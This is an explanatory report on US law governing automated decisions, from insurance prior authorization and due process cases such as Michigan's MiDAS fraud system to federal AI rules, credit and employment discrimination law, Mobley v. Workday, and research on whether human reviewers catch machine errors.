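Suppose an insurer's software would refuse 10,000 requests a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5 percent of patients appeal and careful reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors they see, 40 patients get the care they were wrongly refused. If the law instead allows only doctors to deny requests, a doctor sees all 10,000 files, and a hurried doctor who catches just 10 percent of the errors helps 100 patients. With these numbers, requiring a doctor's decision corrects more errors than relying on appeals as long as the doctor catches more than 4 percent of them.

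Reservation also takes more work than appeals. The 500 appeals, at 30 minutes each, would take 250 hours, or about six hours for each error corrected. Doing 10,000 reviews at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, or about eight hours for each error corrected. If half of the patients appealed, careful reviewers would correct 400 errors, and the hurried doctor would have to catch more than 40 percent of all errors to do better. AI-written appeals could raise the appeal rate to that level. The case for reservation is therefore strongest where people are too ill, frightened or poorly informed to appeal even with AI help.

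The case for requiring a human decision is also stronger when a later correction would come too late. A stroke patient may permanently lose movement if her health plan pays for rehabilitation two months late. A wrongly fired worker can get her job back with back pay, but perhaps not the apartment she lost in the meantime. Someone wrongly denied a store credit card, however, can usually wait for a correction. In therapy, there may be no decision to appeal, since harm can build up over weeks of conversation that nobody else sees.

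Reserving a decision for humans works only if there are enough qualified people to make it, and it matters whom a shortage hurts. An insurer that needs more doctors to refuse claims can hire them or refuse fewer. A shortage of therapists hurts patients, who may get no therapy at all. A ban on AI therapy could then leave them worse off than a well-tested system would, and that objection to Illinois's law will grow stronger if such systems prove safe and effective. For insurance, a legislature could protect patients from a shortage by treating a request as approved if no clinician has decided by the deadline. California instead relies on fines for missed deadlines.

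### Why software may approve but not deny

Washington's law explicitly lets algorithms "process and approve" requests but does not let them deny requests without human review. Its sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). A more practical reason for the rule is that a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer, which can see the bill and fix its software, while a wrongful denial falls on a patient who can do neither. Letting algorithms approve requests also saves doctors' time for disputed cases.

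Letting software approve requests but not refuse them has drawbacks. Approving unnecessary treatment raises premiums and can expose patients to surgery they did not need, which is part of CMS's case for WISeR. And if software approves every request it can, doctors see only the files it did not approve, each with an implied recommendation to refuse. Automation bias could then influence the doctor even if the screen shows no score. An insurer could test for this by mixing in some files that the software would have approved and checking how many the doctors refuse.

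The asymmetry suits insurance because approving one patient's treatment does not normally mean refusing another's. It also suits firing, since software can leave a worker in her job without taking anyone else's. It would not work for hiring or renting, where software that approves one applicant for a single job or apartment also refuses everyone else.

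## When government is the decision-maker

Colorado's legislature created protections against automated decisions in 2024 and removed several of them in 2026. People who deal with a government agency also have a constitutional right to due process, which no legislature can repeal. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government.

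### Why the Constitution binds agencies and not companies

Both amendments restrain only government. If a private landlord uses software to reject an applicant, she has whatever rights a statute gives her. If the landlord is a city housing authority, the Constitution applies too, even if the authority uses the same software. A company can come under the Constitution when it exercises government power or acts jointly with officials, but a government contract or heavy regulation is not normally enough. The usual justification for treating government differently is that it can jail people and seize their wages, and that people cannot switch to a competitor. That contrast is weaker where most landlords in a city use similar screening software, but courts have kept the distinction between government and private decisions.

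Due process applies only when the government threatens a person's life, liberty or property. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, "property" has included benefits that the law entitles someone to receive. A tenant is therefore well protected when an agency cuts off their housing subsidy. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants for benefits have a property interest, though many lower courts have protected applicants who meet fixed legal criteria. Someone applying for a government job usually has no property interest in it.

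A person with a protected interest is entitled to notice of what the government intends and why, a chance to respond, and an impartial decision-maker. A balancing test determines the extent of these protections and whether they come before or after the loss.

### The Mathews test

George Eldridge received Social Security disability payments. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and stopped the payments without a hearing. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this was constitutional. Due process is "flexible", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and what it requires depends on three factors:

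1. the private interest at stake,
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk,
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Judges sometimes treat this as rough arithmetic. If a phone call costs an agency $25 and lowers the chance of wrongly taking $2,000 from someone by 10 percentage points, the call prevents an expected loss of $200, so it is worth making. Courts rarely have such numbers, and many interests can't be measured in dollars.

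Eldridge lost partly because he could have a full hearing later. *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, explains that a beneficiary who won the later hearing received all the missed payments. The Court also thought that disability decisions rested largely on medical documents and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need. Each of these reasons can fail when software cuts a benefit. For example, back pay cannot restore an apartment someone lost while waiting or replace home care that a disabled person has already missed.

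### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. For nearly two years, the system could accuse claimants of fraud, determine that they had committed it, and start collecting money from them without any employee looking at the file.

One of its methods was to spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter. A woman who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when she truthfully reported no income. The system would send her an online questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, it would treat the discrepancy as fraud. The penalty could be four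 times the overpayment, on top of repayment and 12 percent interest. An alleged overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest.

Even people who answered a fraud accusation could lose money before it was resolved, as Grant Bauserman did. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that in December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. In September it conceded that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing, and it later returned his money. Teddy Broe, who faced a bill of more than $8,000, missed the accusation because it went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency first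 rejected his appeal as late, then reversed itself as well.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the system had made alone and found that 85 percent of them, about 34,000, were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part, 44 percent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure the employees' effect. But a 44 percent error rate in fraud findings is terrible, even with employees involved.

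This is an easy case under the Mathews test. The private interest was large, because the agency took wages and tax refunds from people who had recently been out of work and accused them of dishonesty. The risk of error was very high, and cheap safeguards would have reduced it: a mailed letter, a statement of why the agency suspected fraud, and a call to the employer to check which weeks the person had worked. The agency had a real interest in catching fraud and saving staff time, but spending half an hour on each of the 40,195 files would have taken about 20,000 hours, or ten employees for a year. At $50 an hour, that would have cost roughly $1 million, compared with the approximately $21 million the state had refunded by 2017.

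The courts took much longer to reach that conclusion, and they never had to decide the whole question. In 2019 the federal appeals court for Michigan let claimants pursue due process claims against individual agency officials, holding that the right to notice and a hearing was clearly established. Suing the state itself was harder, because federal civil rights law does not let people collect damages from a state. Bauserman relied instead on the due process clause in Michigan's own constitution, which did not expressly provide for damages.

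In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that he could seek damages anyway. Under the ruling, people can recover money from the state for a violation of the state constitution unless the constitution assigns enforcement of that right to another branch of government, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right without enforcement is "a mere hope" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2022). Two of the three dissenters replied that only the legislature may create a claim for damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allows damages, but would have denied them in this case. The vote was 4–3, and about 40,000 workers could now sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

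The ruling came before any trial, so the justices assumed that the allegations were true and did not find MiDAS unconstitutional. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. Bauserman complained that nobody had told him the grounds for suspicion or considered his evidence before taking his refund. Neither the ruling nor the claims behind it depended on a right to a human decision-maker. The legislature separately required human review in a law it passed after the scandal. Under that law, the agency may not find fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy, and an employee must examine the facts and independently decide whether the person acted intentionally.

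### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho used a formula to set annual Medicaid care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some of their budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The families sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The lawsuit revealed that the state had built the formula from historical records after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in violation of due process. He also found the notices and the help available for appeals inadequate. He ordered the state to fix the formula, test it regularly and give people a real explanation, but did not require a person to set each budget.

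The ruling went further than most due process rulings because the judge examined the quality of the tool as well as the procedure around it. It also addressed a problem that individual appeals would have missed, since a mother can show that her son needs help at night but can't use his file to prove that a formula rests on a distorted sample.

Arkansas used to let nurses assess disabled people and decide, within a cap, how many hours of home care each received per week. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not change the result. Litigation revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly lowered people's hours.

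A state judge struck down the new method in 2018, in a case brought by Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients. State law requires an agency to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment, and the department had not properly disclosed that it was replacing nurses' judgment with an algorithm. The judge did not base the ruling on due process or the lack of a human decision-maker. In an earlier federal case, a judge had considered the letters announcing the cuts, which did not adequately explain them.

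The rulemaking ground fits algorithms well. Since 1915 the Supreme Court has held that government need not give everyone an individual hearing when it makes a general rule, because people can influence general rules through politics. A formula that sets hours for thousands of people is effectively a general rule, so the public should be able to argue about it before it takes effect. But an agency that skipped this step can cure the defect by following the rulemaking procedure, and Arkansas moved to a different scoring system in 2019. Rulemaking also would not have let Dobbs show that the software had misread her condition.

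### Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis

Courts have disagreed about government use of secret formulas. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had raised students' test scores, and it planned to fire teachers with low ratings. SAS would not reveal the code or the calculations. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal magistrate judge let its procedural due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district also would not rerun the calculation to fix a single mistake, because correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's rating.

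The judge rejected the union's other constitutional claims. One was that the ratings were too inaccurate to be rational, but the Constitution lets government use imprecise methods. He also did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if an agency bases firings on a formula nobody can check, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to use the scores to fire teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The policy did not survive, even though a human had made the final decision about each teacher.

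Eric Loomis lost a similar argument. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, the risk tool also used in bail cases. The report rated him a high risk to reoffend, but the developer would not disclose how the tool weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

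The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use risk scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Any report that contains a score must also contain warnings for judges about the tool's weaknesses, including that it estimates the risk of groups, not individuals. Huq reads these limits as a due process rule requiring a human judge in the loop.

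That is as close as any of these cases comes to a right to a human decision, but the court's reasoning relies heavily on the human's role. Houston's teachers won because they could not check the formula. Loomis could not check the formula behind his score either, but he lost largely because a judge decided the sentence. The court took the judge's word that the score had made no difference. If judges rely heavily on such scores, a question for experiments, then requiring a judge's involvement did more to shield the sentence from challenge than to protect Loomis.

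### What due process requires of the decider

The courts in these cases mostly wanted agencies to tell people what they were accused of or what had changed, explain why, and give them a usable way to contest it. None told an agency to return the original decision to a person. One practical reason is that every claimant already had some right to a hearing before a human official, so lawyers argued about whether the hearing came in time and whether anyone could understand the decision well enough to use the hearing.

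The Supreme Court has also approved fairly mechanical decisions. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), it let the Social Security Administration use a published grid to decide whether jobs existed that a disability claimant could do. An official first had to determine the claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity at a hearing, and the grid then often settled the result. The Court saw no need for the agency to establish again in every case which jobs exist in the national economy. By the same reasoning, an agency can automate the parts of a decision that don't depend on the individual if people can still dispute the facts about themselves.

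Whether software could also conduct the hearing is an open question. *Goldberg* requires an impartial decider who did not take part in the decision under review, so an agency could hardly use the same program to cut off a benefit and decide the appeal. A second, independent system is harder to rule out. Under *Goldberg*, recipients must also be able to shape their argument to what the decider seems to find important, but software can now hold that kind of conversation. For unemployment benefits, a federal statute requires a fair hearing before an "impartial tribunal", a requirement written in 1935 without software in mind.

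A more immediate weakness of due process is that it usually operates through lawsuits that begin after the harm and take years. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the case settled seven years later. Legislatures and executives have therefore added rules that apply before an agency starts using a system.

### The federal rules in M-25-21

The main federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memo but kept much of its substance. The current memo covers a lot of software. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before.

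The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit, employment or government services. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting benefits fraud, assessing the risk posed by immigrants, informing parole or bail decisions, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition.

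For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews, monitor results and train the staff who use it. It must also provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use. People affected must have access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate", which an existing appeals process can provide. These requirements are more explicit about human involvement than the court cases are, though "suited" and "when appropriate" leave agencies considerable discretion.

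A chief AI officer can waive any of these duties for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver with the justification. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and short, the officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible.

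The memo also has two gaps that matter for people like Bauserman. First, it excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It might therefore not cover a federal version of MiDAS that averaged wages and flagged mismatches, however much harm the system did, though it would cover a better system that learned from data. Second, the memo creates no rights for the public, so a person cannot sue under it if an agency denies them the promised human review. A later administration can also withdraw the memo without asking Congress.

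### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the AI. The outlet FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Two high-impact uses at the State Department had no information about appeals. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no update.

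Agencies barely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool the department did not classify as high-impact. Reclassifying a system is easier than waiving its safeguards, because agencies must renew a waiver every year, while the memo requires no safeguards for a use that is no longer high-impact. The Energy Department moved two uses out of the category that month, and the Environmental Protection Agency moved one. Some of these changes were probably right, since one involved records management and two involved general office assistants.

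Homeland Security's AI inventory, updated in July, is harder to accept. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection gave no explanation for downgrading a tool that checks travelers' identity, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabeled a license-plate tracking tool as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. For a new airport screening tool, the department marked the appeal process "not applicable". ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

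In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies a way to keep much hiring software out of the high-impact category. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), AI that screens résumés or recommends rejecting applicants is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the conclusion on it. This resembles California's test for human involvement and creates the same incentive to claim that a person did the work. OPM anticipated that problem better than California did, by requiring agencies to treat the use as high-impact if officials "in practice ratify" the output or if their written reasons merely restate the software's.

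Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that such a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). His objection is strong because those safeguards include testing and monitoring, which can reveal bias against a group that even a careful official would miss when reading one file at a time.

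Careful reading also takes staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department security official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts. The official was speaking about IT work, not decisions on individuals. An agency with too few hiring staff will face the same pressure, and under OPM's test it should then apply the full safeguards.

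### New York and Virginia

State agencies make most of the decisions about unemployment benefits, Medicaid and criminal sentences, and M-25-21 does not govern how they use AI. New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, signed in December 2024, was meant to fill that gap. As first passed, it would have barred agencies from using automated systems in decisions about benefits and rights without continuing meaningful human review, and it required impact assessments every two years.

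Amendments in early 2025 reduced the act largely to disclosure requirements. Agencies must publish information about the automated tools they use in employment decisions, the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems, and the law protects state employees from losing their jobs to AI. An inventory would have helped the families in Idaho and Arkansas, who learned about the formulas only after the cuts. But New Yorkers whose benefits fall must still rely on due process and benefits law to get a hearing.

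Virginia took the opposite approach for criminal justice. A law in effect since July 2025 requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and it prohibits making any of them without a human decision-maker's involvement. Officials may use AI recommendations, which can be challenged in any way existing law permits. The law codifies Huq's reading of *Loomis* and extends it to prosecutors and parole officers. But it does not define involvement, so a judge who glances at a risk score and adopts it has probably complied. It also gives defendants no new right to see how the software reached its recommendation, which is what Loomis had asked for.

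## What federal credit, housing and employment law already requires

Congress wrote the main federal laws on private lending, renting and hiring between 1964 and 1990, mostly to address prejudice and carelessness by people. These laws regulate discrimination, the reasons companies give for their decisions and the accuracy of their records. They apply equally to refusals by software and by people, but they almost never require that a person make the decision.

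### The reasons for a refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a $12,000 car loan. The lender's software refuses her within seconds because her credit report shows an unpaid $4,800 debt that belongs to someone with a similar name.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses someone credit must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the stated reasons to be the principal ones. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

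A notice might list an applicant's unpaid debts and length of employment. The lender doesn't have to explain how either factor counted against her, so she may not learn what length of employment would have been enough.

The regulation's official commentary suggests ways to identify the principal reasons in a scoring system, such as comparing a rejected applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. If she earned 10 points for payment history where they averaged 30, and 15 for length of employment where they averaged 20, payment history is the main reason. Many machine-learning models don't award points like this, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Two respectable methods of explaining the same refusal may then give different lists of reasons. The act has no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender that uses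 one still has to find the real reasons. Lenders have long been subject to this modest explainability mandate. The US Chamber of Commerce objects to Colorado's draft rules as a mandate of the same kind.

The federal government rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but did not change these notice rules, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers.

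### Correcting the record behind the refusal

Because the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires more information in the notice. The lender must name the credit bureau, disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days and can dispute errors in it. It must also tell her that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it.

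A consumer who finds a stranger's debt on her credit report can dispute it with the credit bureau. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the debt collector that reported the debt, and normally 30 days to finish its investigation. If the collector cannot verify that she owes the money, the bureau must delete the entry.

No person has to look at her file at any of these steps. The bureau must "review and consider" what she sends in, but the act does not specify who or what must do this. Courts have focused on the quality of the investigation. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), bank employees handled a dispute mainly by checking that the customer's name and address matched the bank's own computer record. A federal appeals court held that the act requires a reasonable investigation and upheld a verdict for the customer. By the same reasoning, a program that checked the original loan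 papers might well satisfy the act.

The one human role the FCRA guarantees is at credit bureaus, which must provide "trained personnel" to explain to people what is in their files, but these staff have no say over the loan.

Deleting the debt doesn't reopen the application either, so the woman has to apply again, a month or more after the refusal. If the software had misread the income she typed into the form, she could not have used the dispute procedure, because it covers only credit bureaus' reports and the information companies supply for them. An employer, however, must give a job applicant a copy of her background report before rejecting her because of it, which may let her point out a mistake while the job is still open.

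### Discrimination by intent and by effect

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and separate acts cover disability and age for people 40 and over. The Fair Housing Act applies to selling, renting and financing homes and, according to the Federal Register (2026), also protects families with children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lending and also prohibits discrimination based on marital status and receipt of public assistance.

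All of these laws forbid intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A landlord who sets software to mark down applicants with children discriminates intentionally. So does a lender that picks zip codes to keep out Black borrowers, even though the software never sees anyone's race.

Disparate impact doesn't require intent. It arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without an adequate justification. For example, an employer's software might require five years of unbroken employment and screen 500 men and 250 women. If it advances 300 of the men (60 percent) and 90 of the women (36 percent), the women's rate is only three-fifths of the men's. A rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of disparate impact. The software would have had to advance 120 women to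 reach that level. (With ten men and ten women, a gap this wide could easily be chance.)

The employer can defend the requirement by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The women can still win if the employer refuses to use another test, such as total years of experience, that would serve it equally well with less harm. The defense is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

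The employer's liability doesn't change if a recruiter simply confirms the software's list, because the rates are still 60 and 36 percent. Discrimination law therefore gives the employer no reason to add a nominal reviewer.

Disability law comes closest to providing a right to a human decision. Employers must make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, so an applicant whose speech impairment lowers her score in an automated video interview could ask to talk to a person instead. But she has to know what the software measures to make that request, and the employer may offer a different automated test if it works for her.

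### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that employers turned him down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, which was not the prospective employer for any of those jobs.

Federal employment laws define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that a vendor becomes an agent when employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent, even if an employer uses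 one to filter out applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know this would have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be. That is a strong argument for vendor liability, and it answers SafeRent's defense that it only scored applicants. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, but she let the disparate-impact claims go forward.

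In May 2025 Judge Lin let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, called a collective. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those who had applied for jobs since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. Workday argued that its software could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin replied that the software only had to take part in the decision, so even a "low" match score that a recruiter saw could count. A recruiter's careful review can take a decision outside California's rules on automated decisions, but on this reasoning it would not by itself protect the vendor from a discrimination claim.

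Certification at this stage requires little more than plausible allegations, and its only effect was to let applicants get notice of the case and join it. The potential group was very large. By Workday's count, employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period.

Two rulings in 2026 let most of the case proceed. In March, Lin rejected the argument that only existing employees, not applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination act, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument, so a higher court could still end the age claim. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants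 In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this could expose vendors based in the state to claims by applicants who live elsewhere.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to reject the much larger classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

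If rejection rates were the same with and without the AI, that would be good evidence for Workday. But the comparison relies on the accounts of people employers nearly always rejected, and it can't show whether older applicants did worse than younger ones. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a serious gap, because according to Workday their expert did not analyze age, which the available data do not include. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

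### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026). In the order, the administration argues that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever groups have unequal results, so employers have to think about race to avoid being sued. In its view, doing so is itself discrimination and undermines merit.

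Employment guidance was among the first to be withdrawn. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on bias in hiring software, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commission voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, which had set out best practices for screening applicants. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are evidently the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

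In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). A month later, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its own disparate impact rule, saying that courts, "not a Federal agency", should interpret the Fair Housing Act (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*).

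The change in credit goes furthest. On July 21, 2026, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule took effect that amended Regulation B to state that ECOA does not recognize disparate impact, reversing a position that dated from 1977. On the bureau's reading, a lender whose software refuses Black applicants at twice the rate of equally reliable white ones is liable only if someone designed or applied the criteria with that intention. The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. A separate rule from May drops the requirement for small-business lenders to report why they refuse loans, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, so outsiders will find it harder to spot patterns in the refusals.

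The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau mainly argues that its regulation has to match the words of the statute. NCLC replies that congressional reports from the 1970s expressly endorsed the effects test and that Congress has since amended the act several times without changing the test.

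The bureau's reading has some legal basis. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about the consequences of an action, and ECOA has no equally clear phrase. But Congress rarely explains its intention as plainly as it did in those reports, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second suit (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

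A model can learn from past lending data that certain job titles or shopping habits predict default, and these may track race even though nobody chose them for that reason. Critics argue that a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination will miss nearly all such cases. The administration is right that a nervous lender might respond by adjusting scores by race, but the law doesn't require equal approval rates. A lender with a sound business reason for its criteria can keep them unless a less harmful alternative works as well.

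None of these steps repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and NCLC advises that mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, whatever HUD does with its rule. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 stating that federal and state protections remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them. An applicant refused a car loan is worse off than one refused a mortgage, because she must either persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA or rely on her state's law.

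### The Blueprint and the bills in Congress

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed protections that these statutes leave out. Under the last of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate, and quickly reach a person who could fix the problem if a system failed or they wanted to contest its result. The Blueprint also called for human consideration of high-risk decisions in areas such as employment and criminal justice. It never had legal force, and the Trump administration has since abandoned it.

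Two bills would turn parts of that principle into law. The AI Civil Rights Act, sponsored by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on when people can choose a human decision or appeal to a person. It would also ban disparate impact from algorithms in consequential decisions, which would settle the dispute over ECOA for automated lending. The No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying exclusively on software for employment decisions and would let workers dispute the output before a human. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

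## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Laws that require or promise human review mostly assume that the reviewer will notice a system's mistakes and change the result. Colorado's review standard describes a reviewer with the training, evidence and authority to do that, but the law can't guarantee that reviewers will do it in practice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People seem unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make bad systems look acceptable anyway. An agency can answer any objection to a faulty tool by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. This makes the tool easier to adopt but no more accurate, and it lets the vendor and the agency blame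 the employee when the tool fails.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modeled on "greenwashing", for the practice of claiming a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. They cite a draft EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role and so gave companies a reason to make such claims.

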